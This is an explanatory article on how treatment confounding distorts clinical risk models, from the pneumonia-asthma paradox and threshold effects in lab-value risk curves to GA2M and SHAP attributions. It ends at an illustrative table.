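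Cooper and colleagues excluded patients with HIV from the Pittsburgh data because their pneumonia has different causes and outcomes. If these patients had been included, most would presumably have counted as patients without asthma. If they died more often than average, asthma would have looked even safer.

The 46 variables in the 1997 list include ten diseases, among them asthma and chronic lung disease, and a count of how many of the ten a patient has. The count complicates comparisons, because a patient with asthma differs from an otherwise identical patient in both the asthma variable and the count, which is higher by one.

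The additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted has one term for asthma and another for how many of ten diseases a patient has. The asthma term lowers the predicted risk, but the count term is lowest for patients with none of the diseases and rises slowly between one and three. The paper does not report the sum of the two changes, which would show whether the model predicts a lower risk for a patient with asthma than for the same patient without it.

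The split between the disease terms and the count term is also partly arbitrary. Subtracting 0.1 from each disease's term and adding 0.1 to the count term for every disease a patient has would leave all the model's predictions unchanged, but it could make a slightly positive disease term negative. The asthma term may therefore be negative partly because asthma is less deadly than the other diseases on the list. The same caution applies to chronic lung disease, which also had a negative term, but not to the original rule, which did not use the count.

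### Findings nobody wrote down

The Pittsburgh records did not distinguish missing findings from normal ones. In the heart-rate data, for example, zero stands for both. Caruana and colleagues found that 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero and that none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy adults. The model could learn that very slow and very fast heart rates are dangerous, but it had no data on the rates in between.

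A harmful condition can look protective if the database treats unrecorded conditions as absent and staff miss the condition most often in the sickest patients. Someone who arrives confused or unconscious cannot tell a doctor about their asthma. If nobody else does, the database records them as having no asthma, and if they die, their death raises the death rate of the group without asthma. If staff missed asthma equally often in patients who lived and patients who died, its apparent effect would shrink but not reverse. Nobody has reported how often asthma was missing from the Pittsburgh charts.

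### Do asthmatics with pneumonia die less often?

Asthma makes people more likely to be hospitalized with pneumonia. In *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids*, Ekbom, Quint and colleagues (2019) followed 7,284 Swedish adults for about ten years, and 119 were hospitalized with pneumonia. The rate was 3.35 times as high among the 587 people with asthma, after adjustment for age, smoking, weight and other factors. But the Pittsburgh model concerned people who already had pneumonia, and a condition can make an illness more common without making it more deadly.

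*Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014), the study closest to the Pittsburgh project, followed 4,079 patients with community-acquired pneumonia over 12 years. The 139 asthmatics had about the same rates of death and mechanical ventilation as the other patients. With so few asthmatics, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

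The result was different for influenza. *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2013) compared asthmatic and non-asthmatic patients in 75 British hospitals during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The asthmatics were much less likely to have a severe outcome, defined as death or the need for a high-dependency or intensive care unit, although only about 17% of the patients in each group had pneumonia.

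Studies disagree on whether covid-19 patients with asthma are less likely to die. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* pooled seven studies from Europe, Asia and the Americas and found no clear difference, while *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* pooled Spanish studies and found fewer deaths among asthmatics. *Factors associated with improved outcome of inhaled corticosteroid use in COVID-19* (Manfra, Chen and colleagues, 2022) also found fewer deaths among asthmatics at a single hospital in Las Vegas.

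The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Study | Patients | Number with asthma | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terraneo and colleagues | 4,079 with pneumonia | 139 | Death | Similar |
| Myles and colleagues | 1,520 in hospital with influenza | 385 | Death, high-dependency or intensive care | 11.2% with asthma, 19.8% without; odds ratio 0.51 (0.36–0.72), or 0.62 (0.36–1.05) after full adjustment |
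| *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* | 2,469 in intensive care with severe sepsis | 142 | Death within 28 days | 21.6% with stable asthma, 35.3% during an asthma attack, 34.4% without asthma |
| *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* | 10,136 with covid-19 | Not given | Death in hospital | Odds ratio 0.87 (0.68–1.10) |
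| *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* | In hospital with covid-19 in Spain | Not given | Death | Odds ratio 0.73 (0.68–0.79) |
| Manfra and colleagues | 202 in hospital with covid-19 | 28 | Death in hospital | Odds ratio 0.22 (0.06–0.85), adjusted for age, sex, weight and other illnesses |

Asthmatics in several other groups of hospital patients also had better outcomes, so the Pittsburgh pattern is not unique to one database. However, the one large study of ordinary pneumonia did not find it. None of these studies shows how dangerous asthma would be without hospital care, because nearly all the patients received it.

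### Age, asthma attacks and admission

Age is the simplest alternative explanation. In the study by Terraneo and colleagues, the asthmatics were 57 on average and the other patients were 66. A rule based only on asthma doesn't adjust for this difference, so age could have contributed to the rule that the Pittsburgh program found. The additive model gives some idea of how much, since in it a patient under 50 has odds of death about a quarter lower than an otherwise identical patient of 70.

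But age cannot be the whole explanation, because the additive model included age and its asthma term was still negative. In the influenza study, adjusting for age barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.51 to 0.49. In the Spanish covid-19 data, the association was present among patients aged 60 and over (0.73) but not among younger ones (0.97).

Some of the asthmatics may have had only mild pneumonia, or none. Viral infections often trigger asthma attacks, which can resemble pneumonia but respond well to treatment. Cooper and colleagues selected patients by the main diagnosis in their records. An abnormal chest X-ray was one of the 46 variables, but they did not require it for inclusion. If doctors had recorded some asthma attacks as pneumonia, asthmatics would have looked less likely to die of pneumonia than they were.

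Myles and colleagues considered a version of this explanation for influenza, in which asthmatics came to hospital with treatable attacks and other patients came with pneumonia. They found pneumonia about equally common in the two groups (17.1% and 16.6%). The explanation could still hold, because more than 80% of the asthmatics had no diagnosis of pneumonia and many of them could have been having attacks. The asthmatics were much more likely than other patients to be in severe respiratory distress (68% versus 35%) but less likely to have a raised breathing rate or altered consciousness, a combination that could fit an asthma attack. In the sepsis study, however, patients having an attack did no better than patients without asthma, although only 17 patients were having one.

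A lower threshold for admitting asthmatics is harder to dismiss. Myles and colleagues thought it unlikely because asthmatics arrived with more breathlessness and lower oxygen levels, and more of them needed oxygen. But if some were having asthma attacks, these signs may have made their infection look more dangerous than it was. Terraneo and colleagues, by contrast, found that asthmatics with pneumonia were less severely ill on arrival than other pneumonia patients, by two standard severity scores and a measure of blood oxygen. A lower threshold would produce this difference, but the asthmatics were also younger, which would improve their scores.

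The additive model used many signs of severity, including blood pressure and blood tests, so it could partly correct for milder illness on arrival, which the original rule could not do. A large sample does not correct for it either. *Association of obstructive sleep apnea with outcomes in hospitalized patients with pneumonia* covered more than 4.9 million US hospital stays and found that 3.3% of patients with sleep apnoea died, compared with 4.8% of the others. Sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, ought to make pneumonia worse. The researchers adjusted for age, obesity, other illnesses, income and type of hospital, but none of these measures how severe a patient's pneumonia was on arrival.

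### Steroids, early arrival and intensive care

The doctors in Caruana's account suggested that asthmatics sought help sooner, and later research gives this some support. There is much less evidence that intensive care explains their lower death rate.

Myles and colleagues tested possible explanations by adding them to their model one at a time and checking whether the odds ratio for asthma moved towards 1. Adjusting for antiviral drugs or antibiotics in hospital made no difference, although asthmatics received both more often. Adjusting for the use of inhaled steroids before admission moved the odds ratio from 0.51 to 0.63, and adjusting for admission within four days of the first symptoms moved it to 0.64. With both steroid use and early admission in the model, the odds ratio was 0.73, and its confidence interval (0.45 to 1.17) included 1, which would mean no difference.

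Myles and colleagues somewhat overstate their findings when they conclude that steroids and earlier admission explain the better outcomes. An odds ratio of 0.73 still favours asthmatics, and the wider model that also adjusted for other differences gave 0.62. The evidence for earlier arrival is also weaker than it first appears, because the typical patient came to hospital two days after falling ill in both groups, and the timing was missing for more than a quarter of patients.

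Such data are hard to interpret. For example, doctors gave steroids in hospital to 46% of asthmatics and 11% of other patients. Asthmatics who received them had much lower odds of a severe outcome than those who did not (odds ratio 0.36), but among the other patients the odds were 3.5 times as high with steroids as without. Steroids are a standard treatment for asthma attacks, so they may have helped the asthmatics. Doctors may have given them to other patients mainly when those patients were already deteriorating, in which case the higher odds in that group are probably due to confounding by indication, as in PREDICT.

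A Spanish study, *Relationship between the Use of Inhaled Steroids for Chronic Respiratory Diseases* (Almirall, Bolíbar and colleagues, 2013), found no sign that inhaled steroids helped. It followed 256 asthmatics with pneumonia, but only 22 used inhaled steroids regularly. One of the 22 died, as did three of the other 234. These numbers are too small to show either a benefit or a harm. Terraneo and colleagues also found that regular use of inhaled steroids made no difference to asthmatics' outcomes.

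Whether it is misleading to rate asthmatics as low risk depends on which kind of care protected them. If it was inhaled steroids taken before admission, patients could keep taking them at home, so a model that rated them as low risk would not mislead a doctor deciding whether to admit them. Asthma would then be a treatment-confounded risk factor for decisions about prescribing inhalers but not for decisions about hospital admission. If it was steroids by drip or intensive care, the model would mislead the doctor, because a patient sent home would lose that care.

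The intensive-care explanation works only if asthmatics with pneumonia often go to intensive care. Caruana and colleagues write that they usually did. In the Spanish study, 88 of the 256 asthmatics were admitted to hospital and only 8 to intensive care, about 9% of those admitted. In the British influenza study, the share of asthmatics who reached a high-dependency or intensive care unit was at most 11.2%, because the count of severe outcomes includes every such admission. If intensive care cut the mortality of the asthmatics who received it by 12 percentage points, as in the earlier invented example, a 9% admission rate would lower mortality among all hospitalised asthmatics by only about one point, which could hide a small added danger but not a large one.

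American hospitals in 1987 and 1988 may have used intensive care differently. The nearest evidence is *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease* (Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues, 2011), which covers residents of Rochester, Minnesota, who had serious infections with pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, between 1964 and 1983. It found no significant difference in intensive-care admission between patients with and without asthma, but only 11 patients had asthma.

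Covid-19 studies cover far more patients and allow a rough check of whether intensive care explains why asthmatics survived. If it does, asthmatics should be admitted to intensive care more often than other patients and die less often. *Effect of Preexisting Asthma on the Risk of ICU Admission* lists ten studies that reported both rates, and only two show this pattern. In five, asthmatics had higher rates of both, and in three they had lower rates of both. These are raw percentages, and sicker patients are more likely both to enter intensive care and to die. But the figures don't support the idea that asthma commonly looks protective because asthmatics are admitted to intensive care more readily.

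Care may therefore explain part of the Pittsburgh pattern, with steroids and early arrival somewhat better supported than intensive care, but the evidence does not establish that aggressive care was the main cause. Milder illness on admission is still a serious alternative explanation. None of the 46 variables records steroids, intensive care or how long a patient had been ill, so reanalysing them could not settle the question. The doctors' worry about sending asthmatics home was still reasonable, because they could not have known from these data that it was safe.

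### How chest pain changed its name

Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care also explained why the additive model linked a "history of chest pain" to lower risk. They said they would remove or edit the term if further investigation supported this. In 2017 Caruana grouped chest pain with heart disease, which he said the model also linked to lower risk. He presumed that patients with these conditions watched their breathing and were already in regular contact with doctors.

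The 1997 paper by Cooper and colleagues instead calls the variable pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing in or coughing that comes from inflammation of the lining around the lungs. Pneumonia often causes it. The 1997 list contains no other kind of chest pain, and the 2015 list contains no pleuritic pain, so the two names almost certainly refer to the same column of data.

The confusion probably comes from a heading in the 1997 table, which lists pleuritic pain under "patient-history findings", beside age and previous diseases. In medicine, a patient's history covers everything the patient reports, including symptoms that began that morning. A reader who takes "history" in its everyday sense will assume the pain is an old complaint.

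The label for blood pressure also seems to have changed, from systolic (the higher number in a reading) in the 1997 table to diastolic (the lower number) in the 2015 paper. The difference matters because a reading of 50 is slightly low for diastolic pressure but an emergency for systolic pressure.

The name of the chest-pain variable affects which explanation seems natural. "History of chest pain" suggests a heart patient who knows the local doctors and gets seen quickly, while "pleuritic pain" suggests someone whose pneumonia causes pain. Pleuritic pain might still bring a patient to hospital sooner, but it might also be a sign of a less dangerous kind of pneumonia, or of a patient alert enough to describe the pain. Patients too confused to report pain would be recorded as having none, and confused patients are more likely to die. The model had a separate term for altered mental status,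 which would correct for some of this effect.

The asthma research is only indirect evidence of what pleuritic pain predicts. Terraneo and colleagues found that asthmatics had more pleuritic pain than other pneumonia patients, along with milder pneumonia and similar mortality. This is consistent with the pain not predicting greater danger, but it cannot separate the effect of the pain from that of asthma or younger age. A direct test would compare mortality between pneumonia patients with and without pleuritic pain who were similar in age and alertness.

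Whether the model's term for pleuritic pain needs editing depends on why the pain predicts lower risk. If it marks a milder illness, patients who have it are at lower risk at home as well as in hospital, and removing the term would make the model less useful for deciding whom to admit. If these patients did better because doctors treated them more intensively in hospital, keeping the term could deprive them of that treatment.

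## Treatment effects in the risk curves of laboratory values

Many of the inputs to a hospital model are numbers, such as blood pressure or the amount of a waste product in the blood, rather than yes-or-no entries like asthma. Doctors often start or step up treatment when such a number passes a round figure. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, argue that these thresholds produce recognisable patterns in a model's risk estimates. They can make the sickest patients look safer than moderately sick ones.

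The method uses a generalized additive model, which predicts risk by adding up one contribution from each feature. A feature's risk curve is the graph of its contribution. The curve for creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, shows how the predicted risk changes with the creatinine level when all other recorded findings stay the same.

### How a threshold bends a risk curve

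Suppose a patient's untreated risk of death rises from zero by 5 percentage points for every unit of some blood measurement, and a treatment brings the risk to 15% whatever the level. Below a level of 3, the untreated risk is under 15% and treatment would increase it, so the best policy is to treat everyone above 3.

The table uses these invented numbers to compare two other policies. Under the strict policy, doctors treat everyone at 5 or above and nobody below. Under the loose policy, the share of patients they treat rises steadily from none at 4 to all at 8.

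| Level | Untreated risk | Observed risk, strict policy | Share treated, loose policy | Observed risk, loose policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 25% | 15% | 25% | 22.5% |
| 6 | 30% | 15% | 50% | 22.5% |
| 7 | 35% | 15% | 75% | 20% |
| 8 | 40% | 15% | 100% | 15% |

Under the strict policy, observed risk climbs to almost 25%, drops abruptly to 15% at the threshold and stays there. Patients with values between 3 and 5 have an avoidable risk of up to 10 percentage points. Under the loose policy, observed risk peaks at just under 23% and then falls gradually. A patient with a value of 8 therefore appears safer than a patient with a value of 4, although the patient at 8 would be twice as likely to die without treatment.

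The earlier formula for observed mortality, r − πB, applies at each level x of the measurement, so observed risk falls as x increases wherever the average benefit π(x)B(x) grows faster than the untreated risk r(x). Between levels 6 and 7 under the loose policy, untreated risk rises by 5 points and the average benefit rises by 7.5, so observed risk falls by 2.5.

Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight such cases. They combined four assumptions about the treatment (it flattens the risk, limits it, lowers the measurement itself or gives everyone the same benefit) with either strict or loose adherence to a threshold. Every resulting distortion was either a jump or a change of direction.

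If treatment starts at a strict threshold and its benefit is the same at every level, risk drops at the threshold and then climbs again. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) had already described a similar pattern in intensive-care records, where risk rose with systolic blood pressure but dropped slightly at 175, 200 and 225. The paper attributes the drops to more aggressive treatment above each threshold, but warns that additive models are not causal.

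A well-placed treatment threshold produces no jump or peak in the risk curve. If doctors in the invented example treated everyone above 3, observed risk would rise to 15% and level off. The model would then predict 15% for a patient at level 8 whose untreated risk is 40%. A risk curve can therefore look medically sensible but be dangerous to use when deciding whom to treat.

### Two tests for jumps and peaks

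Lengerich and colleagues built their additive models from decision trees, which produce risk curves made of many small steps. Methods that fit smooth curves can miss a sudden jump.

Their first test looks for discontinuities. At each threshold in the curve f, it replaces the step with a straight line between the neighbouring points, giving an altered curve f̃. It then compares how well the two curves account for the patients' outcomes:

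T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

A large positive T means the outcomes are more probable under the step than under the line. The comparison somewhat favours the step, because the model fitted the step to the data, while the line only joins two points on the fitted curve.

The second test looks for changes in the risk curve's direction. It calculates the slope at each threshold, records only whether the curve is rising or falling, and applies a standard statistical method for finding where a sequence changes. For both tests, the researchers estimated uncertainty by refitting the model to 100 random resamplings of the patients.

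They restricted the second test to peaks because valleys usually reflect a healthy middle range, with higher risk on both sides. In the pneumonia data, for example, the creatinine curve has a valley around 1 milligram per decilitre (mg/dL), a healthy level, and a peak around 3.5 mg/dL. Few diseases would make a moderate level more dangerous than an extreme one, so a peak is more likely to reflect treatment or some other hidden difference between patients.

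Neither test could have found the asthma problem, because a yes-or-no condition has no curve that could show a jump or a peak. Someone has to know that asthma is dangerous to recognize that its negative weight is odd. The tests would also miss a curve that merely rises too slowly, which is how attenuation would appear in a laboratory value.

### Results from the pneumonia records

Lengerich and colleagues first applied the approach to the pneumonia database in which the asthma paradox was found. Their model lowered the predicted odds of death by more than 30% for patients with chest pain, by 20% for those with a history of asthma and by 18% for those with chronic lung disease. An asthmatic whose predicted risk would otherwise be 10% would get a prediction of about 8%.

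The estimates did not depend on the type of model, so other accurate models of these records would probably learn them too. But the asthma and chest-pain effects would also appear across models if they came from milder illness on admission or any of the other possible causes.

Several measurements had unusual risk curves. Higher creatinine was associated with lower mortality above 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney failure. For blood urea nitrogen, another waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, risk rose steeply between 30 and 40 mg/dL and then stayed level up to 80. The change at 40 was sharper for men than for women, which the researchers interpret as a sign that doctors followed that threshold more strictly for men.

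Both patterns fit an effective treatment that begins at a threshold. The blood-pressure curve fits less well. Risk jumped as systolic pressure fell below 80, which Lengerich and colleagues also attribute to a treatment threshold. But if doctors had started an effective treatment at 80, patients just below that level should have been safer than those just above it. Treatment could still explain the jump if doctors had already raised the pressure of patients who responded, leaving the sickest below 80. The jump could also occur because low blood pressure becomes an emergency at that point.

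### Thirty years of intensive care at one hospital

The researchers then compared three versions of MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They used MIMIC-II (24,509 hospital stays), MIMIC-III (27,349) and MIMIC-IV (76,540), and they describe the three versions as covering three decades of care.

Some irregularities faded over time. In the oldest version, risk rose sharply as blood urea nitrogen went from 20 to 35 mg/dL and then levelled off. In the newer versions the rise was much smaller. Lengerich and colleagues say this is probably because treatment had improved and doctors had begun to consider this measurement alongside others. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 also became smoother, but one at 80 remained. Such jumps would make sense if doctors treated patients less aggressively after those birthdays.

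The sodium curve kept its odd shape in all three versions. Predicted risk rose on both sides of the healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), as doctors would expect. But it began to fall above 150, and patients above 155 had a lower predicted risk than patients at 145. In MIMIC-IV, the use of water and electrolyte replacement increased at about 150. The researchers conclude that doctors treated severe cases aggressively and mild ones too little.

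For creatinine, the reversal grew stronger from MIMIC-III to MIMIC-IV. In the newest data, patients with moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL had the highest risk, and risk dropped sharply at higher levels. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for unstable patients, rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL.

Lengerich and colleagues think the therapy brought the risk of patients with very high creatinine below that of patients with healthy levels. They suggest that giving it to more patients with lower levels could save lives. Unlike the doctors who explained the asthma rule, they could check whether the treatment they suspected became more common where the risk fell.

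### Does treatment explain the curves?

If a treatment becomes more common at a threshold, this suggests a treatment effect in the risk curve, but the strength of the evidence depends on how abruptly the risk changes there. *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* (2014) describes the ideal case, in which every family doctor prescribes statins to all patients whose risk score is above 20% and to no others. Patients just above and just below the threshold are almost alike apart from the statins, so a jump in cholesterol levels at the threshold measures the drug's effect.

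The sodium and creatinine curves are further from this ideal. Risk falls over a range of values instead of jumping at a single value, and a patient with a creatinine of 8 mg/dL may differ from one with 4 in much more than treatment. Use of the dialysis therapy also first rises at 3 mg/dL, where the region of highest risk begins, and only the second rise, at 6, comes where risk is falling. The treatment rates come from MIMIC-IV alone, so they cannot show that changes in treatment caused the changes between versions.

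Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that firm causal conclusions would require prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. They also caution that their simulations simplify how doctors make decisions and that intensive-care records may not represent other kinds of care. Some apparent jumps may come from ranges with few patients, although the resampling helps identify these.

Other intensive-care data only partly support the sodium reversal. *Altered consciousness mediates the effect of hypernatremia, but not hyponatremia, on mortality* covers 195,568 patients across the United States. Compared with patients whose sodium was between 135 and 140, the adjusted odds of death were 1.89 times as high for those between 145 and 150 and 1.86 times as high for those at 150 or above. The risk levels off without clearly falling, but grouping together everyone at 150 or above could hide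 a peak followed by a decline.

In *Prognostic consequences of borderline dysnatremia*, mortality rose steadily with the severity of high sodium, from 22.5% in borderline cases to 54.5% in severe ones. Unlike the MIMIC curves, these figures are not adjusted for other illnesses. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors everywhere treat severe cases so well that these patients are less likely to die than patients with mild ones.

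#### Creatinine and long-term dialysis

Very high creatinine may mark a different kind of patient, one on long-term dialysis, whose levels can stay high for years. In acute kidney injury, the kidneys fail suddenly, often because of sepsis or another life-threatening illness. *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* (Chan and Ostermann, 2013) reviews a comparison of 797 intensive-care patients on long-term dialysis with 1,847 who needed dialysis for acute kidney injury. In intensive care, 20.8% of the long-term dialysis patients died, compared with 54.1% of those with acute kidney injury.

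Long-term dialysis patients have higher crude mortality than patients without kidney failure, but Chan and Ostermann cite two studies that found similar one-year mortality after adjustment for age, severity of illness and type of admission. If dialysis patients make up much of the group with very high creatinine, an adjusted risk curve could fall back to about the level of patients with healthy kidneys even if doctors treated nobody differently at 3 or 6 mg/dL.

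Even a small number of patients already on dialysis can have this effect. They accounted for 1.3% of admissions to British intensive-care units, and at that rate MIMIC-IV would contain about 1,000 such stays. Lengerich and colleagues mention that a model may underestimate the danger of chronic kidney disease, but they do not report the creatinine curve separately for patients on dialysis.

Creatinine would still be a treatment-confounded risk factor under this explanation, because dialysis keeps these patients alive. But this would not mean that patients with acute kidney injury and a creatinine of 4 should start dialysis sooner.

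Higher creatinine can be associated with lower mortality even among patients who all receive dialysis. In *Continuous renal replacement therapy outcomes in acute kidney injury*, Allegretti, Steele and colleagues (2013) followed 725 patients with acute kidney injury who had started continuous dialysis at Massachusetts General Hospital, counting long-term dialysis patients separately. Those with creatinine above 3 mg/dL when treatment began had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.92).

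Everyone received continuous dialysis, so unequal access to it cannot explain this difference. Allegretti and colleagues suggest that high creatinine may partly reflect greater muscle mass, since muscle produces it. Excess fluid may also affect the reading, and patients whose kidneys were already weak may need dialysis after a less severe illness. Selection could also contribute, because a patient who starts dialysis with low creatinine must have needed it for some other reason, which may be more deadly.

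#### Trials of earlier dialysis

Randomised trials have tested the suggestion that more patients with moderately raised creatinine would benefit from dialysis. In the largest, Bagshaw, Wald and colleagues (2020) assigned 3,019 critically ill patients with acute kidney injury to start renal replacement therapy within 12 hours or to wait until a clear need arose. Average creatinine at the start was 3.6 mg/dL in the early group and 3.4 mg/dL in the other, close to the peak of the risk curve.

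Within 90 days, 43.9% of the early group and 43.7% of the other group had died. Survivors in the early group were more likely to still need dialysis (10.4% versus 6.0%). *Timing of renal replacement therapy initiation for acute kidney injury* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) combined 11 trials with 5,086 patients and also found no reduction in deaths, but more low blood pressure and infections with early treatment. *Selection of timing of continuous renal replacement therapy* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 12 trials of the continuous form and again found no significant benefit from an early start.

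These trials are strong evidence against using the therapy more widely simply because risk peaks at moderate creatinine levels. They do not show that the therapy fails to help patients with very high levels. Bagshaw and colleagues excluded patients who needed dialysis urgently or had advanced chronic kidney disease, and 61.8% of the patients assigned to wait eventually received the therapy. It could therefore account for some of the fall in the curve without helping patients at the peak.

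Hospital records alone would not have settled whether early dialysis helps patients with acute kidney injury. *The early bird in renal rescue* used MIMIC-IV records to imitate a trial of early dialysis in 7,607 of these patients. One statistical method gave a death rate about 35% lower with early treatment, but two others showed no benefit and possibly some harm.

### Swallowing problems and anaemia in Alzheimer's disease

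Researchers still often attribute a surprising predictor to the care that patients received, without testing that explanation. A recent example is *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Alkam, Tarshizi and Van Benschoten, 2026), which used a weighted sample representing 88,875 US hospital stays in 2017, 4.7% of which ended in death.

In the main regression, difficulty swallowing was associated with 43% lower odds of death and anaemia with 12% lower odds. Neither condition is good for a patient with dementia, and difficulty swallowing can cause pneumonia by letting food into the lungs. Alkam and colleagues suggest that once staff record a swallowing problem, they take precautions such as changing the patient's diet and calling in a speech therapist. They think anaemia may similarly mark patients who are monitored more closely. They explain a protective effect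 of intensive-care admission the same way, but their published regression results don't include admission as a variable.

The explanation is plausible for swallowing problems, but the study did not compare the care of patients with and without them. The regression also adjusted for malnutrition and for pneumonia from inhaled food, so its estimate leaves out two of the main ways difficulty swallowing kills. Staff may also be less likely to assess swallowing in patients who die soon after arrival, which would make the recorded cases look safer.

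The case that care explains the effect of anaemia is weaker. Anaemia lowered the risk of death in one of the paper's regressions but raised it in the other, a logistic regression built for prediction. Swallowing problems lowered the risk in both. Because the effect of anaemia changes sign between two models of the same hospital stays, it may not need an explanation in terms of care.

Alkam and colleagues propose that a high predicted risk could prompt staff to arrange early nutritional screening and, for patients with known or suspected swallowing problems, a speech therapist's assessment. If their explanation is right, using either regression this way would make the assessment less likely for the patients it protects, because a recorded swallowing problem lowers the predicted risk.

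## How the paradox appears in intelligible models and in feature attributions

A reviewer can check for a treatment-confounded risk factor by fitting an intelligible model and reading its terms. For a model that can't be read directly, the reviewer can compute feature attributions, which measure how much each feature moved an individual patient's prediction. Either method can show that a model predicts lower risk for asthmatics than for other patients, but some displays of the results omit this.

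### How a GA2M adds up a patient's risk

The additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the Pittsburgh records was a GA2M, a generalized additive model (GAM) that also includes some pairs of features. Its formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where p is the predicted probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the risk curve of one feature and each fᵢⱼ is a term for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case with straight lines for curves and no pairs.

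The curves come from boosted decision trees. The program starts from the baseline and goes through the features one at a time. For each feature, it fits a very small tree to the model's remaining errors, splitting patients only by that feature, and adds a small fraction of the result to the model. After many rounds, the trees for each feature, such as age, add up to a curve made of small steps. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamplings of the patients, averaged the results, and used the spread between runs to draw error bars.

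After fitting the single-feature curves, the program ranks pairs of features by how well they explain the curves' remaining errors. The 46 pneumonia variables form 1,035 possible pairs. Caruana and colleagues kept 10, a number they chose by testing on held-out patients, which brought the total to 56 terms. The term for age and cancer, for example, gives the highest risk to the youngest cancer patients, whereas among patients without cancer, risk rises with age.

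The program also shifts each term so that it averages zero over the training patients, and adjusts the baseline to compensate. A term's value is then positive if the finding raises risk compared with the average patient, and negative if it lowers risk.

A patient's score, in log odds, is the sum of the baseline and all the terms. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a probability, so a score of −3 means a 4.7% chance of death, −2 means 11.9% and 0 means 50%. The same term can therefore change the probability by different amounts for different patients. A term of −0.22 lowers one patient's risk from 50% to about 44.5% and another's from 5% to about 4%.

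### The 2015 pneumonia model

The GA2M had an AUC of 0.857 on the test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It also beat two methods whose models are too complicated to read, random forests (0.846) and a form of boosted trees (0.849). A GAM without pairwise terms scored 0.854, so most of the gain over logistic regression came from the curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts chose for age and the other measurements. When Caruana and colleagues trained the GA2M on the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

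The graph of the asthma term has two levels, with the lower one for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues drew all the single-feature graphs to the same vertical scale so that readers could compare them. Later estimates by Lengerich and colleagues from the same database work out to about −0.22 for asthma, −0.20 for chronic lung disease and below −0.36 for chest pain, while a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point. The asthma effect is small next to the model's strongest terms, and a reader is more likely to notice its direction than its size.

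Reading a whole model turned up suspicious patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain that, according to Caruana and colleagues, the 1990s project had not recognised. *Neural Additive Models* points out that graphs like these describe exactly how an additive model computes its predictions. They do not show why patients with a given finding lived or died.

### SHAP and the asthma weight

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method that works on any model. SHAP divides the model's output for one patient among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

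Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With M features in all, the attribution for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the average output when feature i becomes known. The first bracket weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over all the orders in which the features could become known. A patient's attributions add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction.

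Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown features with values from randomly chosen patients, ignoring any correlation with the known features. In an additive model without pairwise terms, learning feature i then changes the output by the same amount regardless of the order in which features are learned, so the Shapley formula reduces to the feature's own term minus that term's average. For a yes-or-no feature, this equals the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

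Take the weight of −0.31 on asthma from the earlier invented example, and suppose that 8% of patients have asthma:

with asthma: −0.31 × (1 − 0.08) ≈ −0.29

without asthma: −0.31 × (0 − 0.08) ≈ +0.02

The centred asthma term in a GAM would have the same two values. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved that interventional SHAP recovers the terms of any GAM without pairwise interaction terms, however strongly its features depend on each other. For such a model, a reviewer learns nothing from SHAP that the curves do not already show. If the model includes pairwise terms, SHAP divides each one's contribution between its two features, so two patients with asthma can get different attributions for asthma.

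The attribution also depends on the comparison group. In a lung clinic where 80% of patients have asthma, the same weight would give asthmatics an attribution of −0.06 and everyone else +0.25.

The name "interventional" can mislead because the intervention changes only the model's input, not the patient's lungs or the doctor's decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that this version shows how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. The −0.29 is correct for a model that estimates risk under usual care. If every patient in the invented hospital had received standard care, the weight would have been +0.61 and an asthmatic's attribution about +0.56.

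### Lists of a patient's main risk factors

Many explanations show only the few features that matter most for one patient. This table gives invented contributions for an 86-year-old with asthma.

| Finding | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | +0.80 |
| Age | +0.35 |
| Fast breathing | +0.30 |
| Asthma | −0.29 |
| Raised blood urea nitrogen | +0.23 |
| Fluid around the lung | +0.12 |

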